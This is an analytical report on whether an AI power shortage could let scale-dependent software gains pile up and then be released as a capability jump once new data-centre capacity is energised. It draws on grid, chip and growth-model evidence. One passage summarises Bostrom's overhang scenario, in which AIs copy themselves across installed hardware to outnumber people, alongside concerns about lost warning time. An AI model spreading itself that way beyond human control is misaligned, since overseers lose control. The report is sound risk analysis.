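# Algorithmic overhang from an AI power shortage: do software gains build up and get released when new capacity arrives?

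## The argument and the terms it needs

An algorithmic overhang is a stock of software improvements that bring no benefit until more computing power becomes available. Progress in artificial intelligence comes from both better software and more hardware, and one can advance faster than the other. Electricity is one thing that could hold the hardware back, because data centres cannot run without power, and a power station or a large grid connection can take years to build.

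The worry concerns what happens if AI developers reach a power cap, a period in which available electricity, not chips or money, limits how much AI hardware can run. In this scenario, researchers keep finding better ways to design models, prepare data and organise training. Some of these improvements work immediately on the machines already running, and users see them as better or cheaper models. Others need much larger training runs than the power supply allows, so they stay in internal notes or in code that nobody has run at full size. Then new plants or grid connections come on line, and finished data centres receive power and can start up, a moment called energisation. Developers can suddenly run far more hardware than before, and this report calls the arrival of that capacity the release. They can now apply several years of software ideas with more computing power than they have ever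 had, so capabilities jump, and people who had grown used to slower progress have little time to react.

### Compute, efficiency and their product

Compute means the amount of calculation available for AI work, which researchers count in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Training compute, T, is what a developer uses in the final run that trains one model. Experimental compute, E, is what it uses in research runs that test ideas. E is usually much larger than T. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that OpenAI spent 10% of its 2024 research and development compute on final training runs and 90% on experiments. A power cap therefore limits the search for new software as well as the size of models. A company with that split could in principle make its final runs up to ten times larger without any new power, but only if it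 gave up every experiment.

Algorithmic efficiency, written A, is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a model of a certain quality took 900 units of compute last year and takes 300 this year, A has tripled. Cunningham and colleagues track the compute needed to match the pretraining loss of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts unseen text. The compute needed fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a faster rate for software progress as a whole, with the compute needed for a given capability falling several-fold each year and possibly tenfold or more. That figure includes gains from both better training data and better algorithms, so "algorithmic" is a slightly loose term for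 it. Over a two-year power cap, A would grow by a factor of about 6 at the slower rate and 100 at tenfold a year.

Effective compute is the product of the two, A × T, so a run with twice the hardware counts the same as a run with twice the efficiency. Suppose T grows 4.5-fold a year and A threefold, both in line with the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect. Effective compute then grows about 13.5-fold a year. If a power cap holds T flat for two years while A keeps tripling each year, effective compute still rises ninefold, and models get the full benefit during the shortage. If T then rises tenfold when the cap ends, effective compute goes from 9 to 90 times its starting value. The whole jump comes from hardware, because models already had the software gains. Without the cap, effective compute would have reached about 182 times its starting value by the same date, so developers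 are still behind the old trend after the jump.

This arithmetic produces an overhang only if A depends on the size of the run. Suppose the same two years of software work multiply effective compute by nine in a large run but by only three in the runs that the cap allows. The release then raises effective compute from 3 to 90, which is thirtyfold instead of tenfold. The extra factor of three is the algorithmic overhang. Cunningham and colleagues make the corresponding caveat about their own model, that capability follows the simple product A × T only if software gains are worth the same at every scale.

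### Two opposite overhangs

Overhangs also occur outside AI. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) gives the World Wide Web as an example. The web went very quickly from an obscure technical standard to a household name because most of what it needed, such as computers in homes and offices and modems to link them, was already in place.

The older and better-known version in AI is the hardware overhang, in which there is plenty of compute but no software that can make full use of it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) calls it a "computing overhang". In that paper's scenario, computing power keeps doubling while the algorithms for human-like general intelligence prove very hard to find, so huge amounts of cheap computing power are available when somebody finally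 writes them. Operators or the AIs themselves can then copy the software across the installed machines, so that AIs soon outnumber people, and each copy might run thousands or millions of times faster than a human mind. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's book, lists three drawbacks: less opportunity to respond during the transition, less chance of limiting how much hardware an AI can reach, and better odds for small projects, which are less likely to put safety first.

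Sandberg (2010) set out this logic before the book appeared, in *Why early singularities are softer*, after a joint talk with Carl Shulman. They expected AI to arrive gradually if hardware is the limit, because the first human-level AI would need about as much hardware as its builders could afford. That would leave none for extra copies, and growth would then be limited by the supply of hardware. If software is the limit, they expected AI to arrive suddenly, because hardware would keep improving past the point where it was sufficient, and the eventual software breakthrough could then set off a sharp change.

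A power cap puts AI on the hardware-limited side of that scheme, where the transition is gentle. Anyone who fears a power-driven jump has to explain why it would not be gentle. The usual explanation is that Sandberg and Shulman had in mind hardware that grows steadily, at the pace of Moore's law or its successor, whereas new electricity may arrive all at once, after software has run ahead.

Debates on pausing AI, which AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* discusses, raise the reverse worry. If a rule keeps training runs small while compute stays plentiful, developers could scale up quickly once the rule is lifted. Under a power cap, developers instead have surplus software and too little electricity.

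| | What is in surplus | What is missing | What sets it free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware overhang (Bostrom) | Compute | Software for powerful AI | A software breakthrough |
| Hardware overhang (pause debates) | Compute | Permission for large training runs | The end of the rule |
| Algorithmic overhang (power cap) | Software that needs larger runs | Electricity for more hardware | Energisation of new capacity |

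Usage outside this table is inconsistent. Researchers use "compute overhang" and "hardware overhang" in several senses, and *Taboo "compute overhang"*, an online forum post, advises people to define the terms each time or drop them. The forum post *Prediction we are in an algorithmic overhang* uses "algorithmic overhang" for hardware that has outrun algorithms, the opposite of the sense in the table. A commenter there complained that one could justify either usage but not both. The entry *Computing Overhang* on the forum LessWrong gives another meaning, in which new algorithms suddenly get far more out of existing machines.

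### Discontinuity and warning time

A discontinuity is progress at one moment that would have taken much longer on the earlier trend. Its size is the time that progress would have taken, which depends on the trend chosen. In the worked case, effective compute jumps tenfold. That rise would take about eleven months at the pace before the cap, 13.5-fold a year, but a little over two years at the pace during the cap, threefold a year. Because the choice of trend can exaggerate or play down the same jump, a claim about a discontinuity means little unless it states the trend used.

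Effective compute is also only an input. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate its effect on capability by fitting a line through scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one number. The slope implies a gain of about 15 points for each tenfold rise in effective compute. That is close to the 16 points they report between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and its later Claude Opus 4.8. The conversion is crude because it assumes that software and hardware gains are interchangeable, and an algorithmic overhang would violate that assumption.

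Warning time is the time between the first observable sign that a dangerous capability is coming and its arrival. A sign might be a model that does the dangerous task only occasionally or badly. Such models normally appear before stronger ones, but a sudden jump in capability may skip them. Cunningham and colleagues note that sudden increases in capability leave less time to put technical and social safeguards in place. Sandberg likewise feared that a late software breakthrough would find most societies unprepared and leave developers little time to make the systems docile, and that the advantage of moving first would tempt developers to cut corners on safety.

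### Four claims that must all hold

The case for a power-driven jump needs all of the following to be true:

1. Electricity really does limit how much AI hardware runs.
2. Software goes on improving while hardware does not grow.
3. Some of those improvements stay unusable until hardware grows.
4. New capacity arrives in large steps and not as a steady flow.

Evidence of finished hardware waiting for a power connection would support the claim that electricity is the scarce input. If chips or money were scarce instead, a new power station would have little hardware to run. General reports of a shortage don't settle this. Albergotti (2026), in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, heard from several leading AI companies that they might have failed to secure enough energy, chips or data centre leases, and only the first of those concerns electricity.

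Growth models, which relate the rate of new ideas to researchers, AI labour and experimental compute, are the main tool for judging whether software can keep improving on fixed hardware. The usual objection to continued improvement is that testing new ideas takes compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a formula in which, for some parameter values, output only approaches a ceiling as research labour grows and compute stays fixed. By contrast, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) identifies innovations, such as layer normalisation, that make models more efficient even under very tight hardware limits, and reports measurable gains from such methods in small language models.

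But gains of that sort are useful straight away, so they cannot form a stock. A healthy flow of better software during a shortage is therefore not in itself a sign of an overhang, and the claim that some improvements stay unusable needs its own evidence. The improvements at issue are scale-dependent, meaning that their benefit is small, absent or negative in small training runs and grows with the size of the run. Many past improvements were of this kind, according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. Evidence on the claim comes from experiments in which researchers train models of different sizes with and without a given improvement, and from the training records that AI companies make public.

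It is unclear how such a stock would build up. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, another summary of Bostrom's book, a reader doubted the hardware overhang because a project would already be using plenty of hardware if hardware were cheap and helpful. Cunningham and colleagues raise a similar doubt about software. Developers who are short of compute have no incentive to look for algorithms that only work at a scale they cannot reach, and could not check them if they found them. A long shortage might instead steer research towards methods that get more out of small runs. Whether a stock builds up then depends largely on whether developers expect the power to come, since a company with a large site due to open in eighteen months has good reason to prepare for it.

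The claim that capacity arrives in large steps depends on evidence from construction and grid records, and from past cases in which some other limit on a technology lifted suddenly. If capacity grew steadily, developers would try out their stored improvements at slightly larger scales every few months and use up the stock without a jump. The size of a step also depends on whose capacity is counted. A site that doubles one company's capacity may barely change the national total, but one company's largest training run would set off the jump. The useful records are therefore the date and size of each energisation at each site, alongside the capacity the company already had.

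## How tight the power limit is and how new capacity arrives

Power shortages delay many American data centres, yet the world's stock of AI chips still grows two- to threefold a year. The shortages therefore limit AI hardware in some places and for some companies, but have not yet stopped growth across the industry.

### Demand against the grid

The power going to data centres has grown by an average of 19% a year since 2000, while US grid capacity has grown by 2%, according to figures from the insurance broker Howden cited in *A ‘mismatch in timing’* (Arshad, 2026). Comparing the two rates exaggerates the gap. Data centres took about 5% of US grid capacity in 2025, so 19% growth adds demand equal to roughly 1% of that capacity in a year, half of what the grid adds. But electric vehicles, heating and new factories also need more power. Rob Gramlich, president of the consulting firm Grid Strategies,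 puts them at about half of all growth in demand in Osmonbekov's *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (2026). On those rough figures, new demand already absorbs everything the grid adds, and the data centres' part of it grows each year.

In *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (2026), Gillett argues that America has enough electricity and that the obstacle is the queue to connect to the grid. Before a new plant or data centre can connect, the grid operator has to study how it will change power flows and whether the network needs upgrades. The median power plant waited less than 20 months in 2005 and 55 months by 2023. Osmonbekov cites Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory research which found that plants that opened in 2025 took a median of five years from connection request to commercial operation. Data centre developers typically ask for a gigawatt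 within two years. But in Gittelsohn and Ma's *Data centers in Nvidia’s hometown stand empty awaiting power* (2025), a spokesman for the developer Digital Realty calls a three-year wait normal in most of the country, and the utility that serves northern Virginia expects some connections to take seven years.

### Late projects and empty buildings

Sightline Climate, a data firm, reported early in 2026 that up to half of the data centre projects due worldwide that year could be late. About 5 GW was under construction and up to 11 GW had no visible construction, although a typical build takes 12 to 18 months. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) adds that more than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 were late, and that Sightline knew of only nine cancellations. Sightline still expected 2026 to beat the record of nearly 6 GW set in 2025. Patrizio's *Up to 50% of data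 center capacity slated for 2026* (2026) reports a July estimate by the firm Currence that puts the late share at 30–50%. That estimate uses the same 5 GW and 11 GW figures, so it is probably not independent of Sightline's.

These estimates measure lateness against dates that developers chose. The pipeline of announced projects is an even looser measure of coming capacity. *‘A bend in the trajectory’* (Munis, 2026) reports figures from the energy analysts Wood Mackenzie, who found that US developers added 25 GW to the pipeline in the last quarter of 2025, half as much as in the quarter before. The pipeline then stood at 241 GW, while Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that all the AI data centres in the world had a capacity of about 30 GW. Only a third of the pipeline was under active development, and Wood Mackenzie's analyst expected that much of the rest would never open. Developers could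 therefore drop a large part of it without changing what gets built.

A lack of power is only one cause of delay. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, writes that local opposition and shortages of skilled workers and equipment threaten even projects backed by big technology companies.

Buildings that stand ready without power are cleaner evidence, and Gittelsohn and Ma found two in Santa Clara, California. Digital Realty applied to build one in 2019, and six years later it was an empty shell waiting for full power. Stack Infrastructure's building nearby had four floors of vacant data halls. Each has a planned load of 48 MW, and the city's utility expects to finish the upgrade that will serve them in 2028. But the two buildings are weak evidence about AI training. Together they would run less than a tenth of the hardware load of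 the largest AI campus, and sites like these serve local cloud customers who pay extra for low latency. Digital Realty spends only 20–25% of a data centre's final cost on the shell, so an empty shell doesn't tie up any chips.

The gap between chips sold and chips running is the best guide to how many chips are idle. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs, counts both in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could perform the same peak number of low-precision operations (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026). Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of these were running if chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, and about 12 million if they take two. A power cap would widen the gap from quarter to quarter.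 But at the only operator for which Epoch AI gives figures, the cloud company CoreWeave, the reported installation time fell from about three months in May 2025 to weeks by the end of that year.

### Votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters rejected data centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, Arshad reports. Early that year, Sightline had counted more than ten new moratorium proposals in state legislatures within a month, including in New York, Michigan, Virginia and Oklahoma. *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) reports that after the elections the analysts Orennia estimated that 191 GW of planned capacity faced new risk, concentrated in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Much of that capacity was already uncertain, like the rest of the pipeline.

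Such freezes would affect capacity after a delay. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives a build time of about two years for a gigawatt site, so a ban on new projects in late 2026 would mainly remove capacity due from late 2028 onwards. Lifting the ban would also take time to have an effect, because developers would only then start to build. A freeze could therefore produce the shortage in the overhang argument, but probably not the sudden release.

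### Hardware is still growing

The supply of AI hardware is growing quickly, which complicates the overhang argument because that argument is simplest when only software improves. Epoch AI estimated that the total computing capacity of AI chips had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling about every seven months. Its latest estimate is that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after roughly sixfold growth in 2023. Total capacity cannot grow faster than quarterly additions for long, so its growth should also fall towards 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

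The leading companies are growing faster than the total. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that, as of November 2026, spending on compute was rising fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. In December 2025, several Epoch AI researchers argued that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. These figures fit that view, but growth might still have been faster with more electricity.

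### What a fixed number of watts allows

Compute would keep growing even if the power supply stopped growing, because each generation of chips does more calculation per watt. An owner who replaces old chips gets more compute from the same power connection. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the efficiency of the best chips doubles about every two years.

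Newer data allow a rough check. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing power at a single site doubles every seven months (3.3-fold a year), and the record for electrical power doubles every ten months (2.3-fold a year). Together, these rates imply that compute per watt rises about 43% a year. Data on OpenAI's fleet imply a slightly lower gain of about 34% a year. Its power rose from 0.2 to 1.9 GW between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, while its compute rose about 17-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

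If a company replaces the chips behind the oldest third of its load each year, the chips it removes are three years old, and the new ones do about 2.7 times as much per watt. Once that cycle is running, the company's total compute grows 40% a year on a constant power supply, provided it can pay for the chips. Better cooling can add a smaller, one-time gain. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) assumes that a site's peak draw is 1.2 times the load of its computing hardware at operators such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 times elsewhere. A site that moved from 1.4 to 1.2 could run 17% more hardware on the same supply.

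Compute would therefore still double under a strict two-year power cap, compared with a six- to elevenfold rise at recent rates. The worked case in the previous section held training compute flat for two years, so it was too severe by about a factor of two.

### Moving compute into training

A company can also enlarge its final training runs by taking compute from other work. Epoch AI bases its estimate of how long this can last on lead times, the delay between planning a project and using it. Buying chips takes about half a year, building an ordinary large data centre one to two years, a very large data centre or a power plant two to three, and a chip factory four to five. Epoch AI's best guess in 2025 was that every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to its lead times, which would slow growth in compute. But it expected training runs to keep growing fivefold a year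 for another one to two years, because companies could give training a larger share of their compute.

The size of that reserve depends on the share of research and development compute that final training runs already use. OpenAI's share in 2024, about a tenth, is fairly typical. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the stock market filings of two smaller Chinese developers to estimate that final runs took 12% of this spending at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. In theory, OpenAI could scale up its final runs at most tenfold, Z.ai about eightfold and MiniMax a little over fourfold. At fivefold growth a year, a tenfold reserve lasts about 17 months. Companies may already have used part of the reserve since Epoch AI made its forecast in 2025.

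Companies could also get more research compute by diverting what they use to serve customers. Serving customers took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, so moving all of it into research and development would at most double the compute available there. Companies are unlikely to move much of it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) finds that demand for model output is growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, and the price of an hour on an AI chip rose by around 30% in early 2026.

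A company can also rent compute that others own. The five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100e, from SpaceXAI, the AI developer formerly called xAI. The deal required no new power and added about a quarter to the estimated 1.19 million H100e that Anthropic had a few months earlier.

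These reserves matter for the overhang because they let a company try its stored ideas before the new power arrives. One large run would take the place of some months of experiments, but it would show which scale-dependent improvements work and bring part of their benefit forward.

### Phases, turbines and grid connections

Very large campuses consist of several buildings, which operators usually switch on one after another. Epoch AI tracks 86 sites, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, using satellite images, permits and other sources. It estimates that the Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, grew from 0.30 million H100e in June 2025 to 0.47 million in December and 0.69 million in March 2026. By November it was the largest tracked site by power, with about 1,037 MW for computing hardware, and its owners plan 1,925 MW by 2028. All of these estimates have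 a wide margin of error, and Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power figures to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Several data centres in the same area can start together when a grid upgrade is finished, because one upgrade can serve many customers. In Santa Clara, for example, the utility's $450 million project is meant for the two empty buildings and for others. Utilities can spread out the start dates by offering provisional connections, which let a data centre start earlier if it accepts interruptions when the grid is under strain.

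On-site generation avoids the queue. Oracle powers the Stargate campuses it builds for OpenAI with on-site gas, while Google and Meta have leaned towards the grid, according to Munis. By Currence's count, sites that generate some or all of their own power make up fewer than 10% of announced projects but nearly half of announced capacity, so the largest campuses are the most likely to escape a grid shortage. Some states now require developers to bring their own power. Developers still have to find generating equipment, and *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector* (Taylor and Reolfi, 2026) lists the limited supply of gas turbines among the obstacles to new fossil plants.

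### One campus as a multiple

Two expansions at one site, OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, would together multiply the company's compute by 1.43 if nothing else changed. Epoch AI estimates that the campus had 0.25 million H100e in December 2025 and 0.51 million in May 2026, and in June Epoch expected it to have 1.0 million by November. OpenAI's total stock at the end of 2025, including Abilene, was about 1.74 million. The May phase would raise that to 2.0 million, a factor of 1.15, and the November phase would raise it to about 2.5 million, a further factor of 1.25.

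Whether a 1.43-fold increase in compute is a jump depends on how fast compute was already growing. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, and at that pace a 1.43-fold increase takes about three months. For a company with a fixed power supply, whose compute grew only 40% a year through newer chips, the same increase would equal about a year of growth.

Epoch AI expects developers to build campuses of several gigawatts before they spread single training runs over distant sites, so the largest campus a company can use, rather than the total, sets a rough limit on its largest run. OpenAI shares some of its sites with Microsoft, so the following is an upper bound on what OpenAI could use.

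| Date | OpenAI's largest site from then on | Capacity (million H100e) | Multiple of the previous largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 0.37 | 1.8 |
| April 2026 | Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 0.45 | 1.2 |
| May 2026 | Stargate Abilene | 0.51 | 1.1 |
| June 2026 (expected) | Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 0.74 | 1.5 |
| November 2026 (expected) | Stargate Abilene | 1.0 | 1.4 |

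Capacity for one run rises almost fivefold in just over a year, from 0.21 million H100e in September 2025, but no single step doubles it. Having several sites in parallel has smoothed the increase.

Companies with fewer sites add capacity in larger steps. SpaceXAI had about 0.6 million H100e in total at the end of 2025. Its newer campus, Colossus 2, then grew from 0.28 million to 1.5 million by November 2026, adding about twice the company's entire earlier stock. This growth came in phases, with 0.56 million running in April, and SpaceXAI has rented part of the campus to Anthropic. The biggest step on Epoch AI's list is Meta's Hyperion, with no capacity at the end of 2026 and an expected 3.7 million H100e in January 2028. Meta's largest site in October 2026, Prometheus, was expected to have about 1.0 million. If Hyperion opened all at once, the capacity of Meta's largest site would nearly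 quadruple, but Epoch AI gives only a completion date and the building will probably open in stages.

Delay makes a step in compute larger if the owner waits for power before buying chips. Each year of waiting gives the owner about 40% more compute per watt, because newer chips are more efficient. Colossus 2 has about 1.6 million H100e per gigawatt of hardware load, and Hyperion should have about 2.3 million because it will hold newer chips. An owner who has already bought chips loses the time without this gain.

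### Local and general shortages

Most of the evidence above concerns local shortages, such as a utility without spare capacity or a county that votes against a project. A company can get out of a local shortage by building in another state, installing gas turbines or renting from a competitor, while other companies remain short of power. The jump in computing capacity then happens at only one company, as with SpaceXAI, whose additions in 2026 equaled only about 6% of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025.

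A general power shortage would hold back every large developer at once. The number of chips sold but not running would grow, or chip sales would fall, and neither has happened so far. The shortage would probably end gradually, because new power plants join the grid one at a time after waits of different lengths. Roughly half of the planned US fossil capacity is in Texas, Louisiana and Pennsylvania, so relief would reach some regions years before others. A sudden nationwide release would need many of these projects to finish together, which is unlikely because of connection queues.

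The largest jump is therefore most likely at a company that depends on one very large, delayed campus and has not rented compute elsewhere in the meantime, though such a company would have a strong reason to rent.

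## Models of software progress while hardware is held back

A power cap slows software research even if every researcher keeps working. How much it slows depends on how quickly the easy improvements run out, and on whether people or AI systems can make up for the experiments that can't be run for lack of electricity. Most forecasts of AI progress start from an equation for this kind of problem, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how an economy produces new ideas.

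### The idea-production equation

For AI software, the simplest version is:

dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left-hand side is the speed at which algorithmic efficiency, A, is rising. E is experimental compute, and k is a constant that fixes the units. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much running more experiments at once speeds up progress. Doubling compute doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1 but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5, because teams working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work.

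The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A as k × E^λ / A^β. Each doubling of A therefore halves the growth rate that a given amount of experimental compute can support if β is 1, and cuts it by 29% if β is 0.5.

A can grow at a constant rate only if E^λ rises as fast as A^β. When E grows at a constant rate, the growth rate of A therefore settles at λ/β times that of E. The ratio λ/β is the return to research, roughly the number of times A doubles each time research effort doubles. The earlier sections estimate that A has grown about threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. If experimental compute grew as fast as the chip stock, the return to research has been close to 1, so the example below sets λ equal to β.

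### A two-year freeze

Suppose A has been tripling every year, and E then stops growing for two years. Multiply both sides of the equation by β × A^(β−1). The left-hand side becomes the rate of change of A^β, and the right-hand side becomes β × k × E^λ, which is constant once E is constant. So A^β rises in a straight line:

A^β = 1 + β × g × t

Here A starts at 1, t is the time in years, and g is A's growth rate when the freeze begins. If A was tripling every year, g is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. λ does not appear because it describes only the response to changes in E.

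With β = 1, A after two years is 1 + 2.2 = 3.2. With β = 0.5, the square root of A is 2.1, so A is 4.4. On the old trend, A would have reached 9. In both cases, progress slows from the first day but does not stop. With β = 1, A rises 2.1-fold in the first year and 1.5-fold in the second, and by the end it is growing about 1.4-fold a year. With β = 0.5, the final pace is about 1.7-fold a year.

A real power cap would be milder, because compute on a fixed power supply can still grow about 40% a year. If experimental compute grows at that pace, A reaches 4.1 with β = 1 and 5.3 with β = 0.5.

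Companies might also choose to slow their software research to train larger models. Suppose a company that gives final training runs a tenth of its research compute, as OpenAI did in 2024, raises the share to 40% when the cap begins. Its training runs become four times as large, and its experimental compute falls by a third. With λ = β = 1, A reaches only about 2.5 after two years instead of 3.2, but effective compute rises almost tenfold instead of 3.2-fold. A company that needs a better model soon has good reason to do this, but it would reach the end of the cap with fewer new ideas.

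### A forecast in which compute sets the pace

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, applied the same equation to the time horizon, a measure of capability tracked by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs. They assumed that the time horizon depends only on effective compute and that experimental compute is the only input to software research. They also drew on data from 2019–2025, when the time horizon and research compute each grew at a constant rate.

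These premises imply that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving compute growth halves horizon growth. This is because slower compute growth affects the horizon both directly, through smaller training runs, and indirectly, through fewer experiments. Adding human researchers to the equation changes little. In a rough calculation with published estimates for OpenAI, halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

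They checked one part of this reasoning on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share nearly the same algorithms but differ in training compute, so plotting horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line with the same slope for each family. A single slope explained 91% of the variation across 30 data points, and 95% after a correction for models that had too little data for their size. The fit covers about four orders of magnitude of compute, though it flattens somewhat at the top. Most of the horizons are estimates from benchmark scores, because METR had not measured those models directly. The check supports the assumed link between compute and capability, but it does not test the idea-production equation, which matters most for a power cap.

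Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. Models then reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability the delay is seven years. The slowdown in this scenario is financial, but one caused by a shortage of electricity would enter the equation in the same way.

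The proportional rule describes software growth after it has settled at a new rate, so it underestimates progress during a short cap. For a freeze, the rule implies no progress, while the equation it comes from gives the 3.2- to 4.4-fold rise above. Whitfill and colleagues leave out the transition to the new rate because software growth adjusts within months when compute is growing fast. With λ = 1, half of the adjustment takes about eight months if experimental compute triples every year, but about two years if compute grows 40% a year. A two-year cap would therefore end before software growth had fallen to its new rate.

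In their data, a 1% rise in training compute lengthens the horizon by about 0.45%. Over the two-year freeze, with training compute flat as well, the horizon would therefore rise only 1.7- to 2-fold, compared with about 11-fold at the starting pace of one doubling every seven months. Even if A kept tripling, the horizon would rise only 2.7-fold.

Later data cast doubt on the assumption of a constant rate. On METR's updated set of tasks, the time horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 but every 131 days from 2023 onward. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. The faster growth could reflect a change in how companies train models, or AI systems doing part of the research, which Whitfill and colleagues exclude by assumption.

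### AI researchers as an input

If AI systems can do AI research, more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Software progress could then speed itself up without new hardware, a process known as a software-only intelligence explosion. A power cap would slow this process far less than it would slow research that depends on experiments.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use a toy model to illustrate when software progress speeds up on fixed hardware. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of AI, so after two months the same chips run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, the four researchers need four and a half, so progress keeps slowing. If the second doubling takes only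 three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and each later doubling comes faster still if the number of papers needed keeps growing at that rate. The dividing line is a return to research of 1, at which each doubling takes twice as many papers as the last.

Suppose that during the same two-year freeze, AI researchers fully replace the missing experiments and their number rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ = β, the growth rate stays constant, so A triples each year and reaches 9, as it would have without the cap. If λ = 1 and β = 0.7, a return (λ/β) of about 1.4, A would rise 36-fold in two years.

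Eth and Davidson took estimates of the return from several fields: 1.4 for image recognition, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. They raised their best guess to between 1 and 4 to account for improvements that these studies miss, such as better prompting and new capabilities. Because researchers in all these fields had growing amounts of compute, Eth and Davidson cut the range to about 0.5 to 2 for a case with fixed hardware, which leaves the outcome open. They put the probability of a software-only explosion at 30% to 60% if hardware stays fixed once AI can fully automate AI research and nobody intervenes.

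One of their reasons for the cut bears directly on the overhang. While compute was growing, researchers could keep inventing algorithms that work only at sizes nobody had tried before, so each new size may have made more easy discoveries possible. With hardware fixed, no new ones would become available in this way, and returns would diminish faster.

They also list ways to work around a compute shortage. A more efficient algorithm reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments. Researchers can test ideas on small models and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from runs that used less than a thousandth of the compute. AI researchers could also remove bugs before a run, choose experiments more carefully and stop unpromising ones early. Training time is another limit, since a new system may need months of training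 before it can contribute, but better algorithms can shorten the runs. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 75% as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into eight months.

Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, built a simulation on the same equation. They give about a 60% chance that, once AI fully automates AI research, software alone produces more than three years' worth of AI progress in under a year, and about a 20% chance that it produces more than ten years' worth. These probabilities depend on their judgement of a few uncertain inputs, including the return to research.

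### Can labour replace compute?

Results for the freeze example now range from 3.2 to 36, and most of the gap comes from the assumption about how well cognitive work can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, plentiful labour can make up for scarce compute, while below 1, research needs both and adding more of only one soon stops helping.

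Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what a software-only explosion requires in each case. In the notation above, with γ for the weight of compute in research:

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ > β |
| Exactly 1 | (1 − γ) × λ > β |
| Below 1 | β < 0, so ideas get easier to find |

The middle row requires a moderately higher return to research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses this form with a weight of 0.7 for cognitive labour, based on US data on labour costs in research and development generally. The return to research must then exceed about 1.4 instead of 1. The bottom row nearly rules out an explosion, because it would require ideas to get easier to find, and in that case constant human effort would already be enough to cause one.

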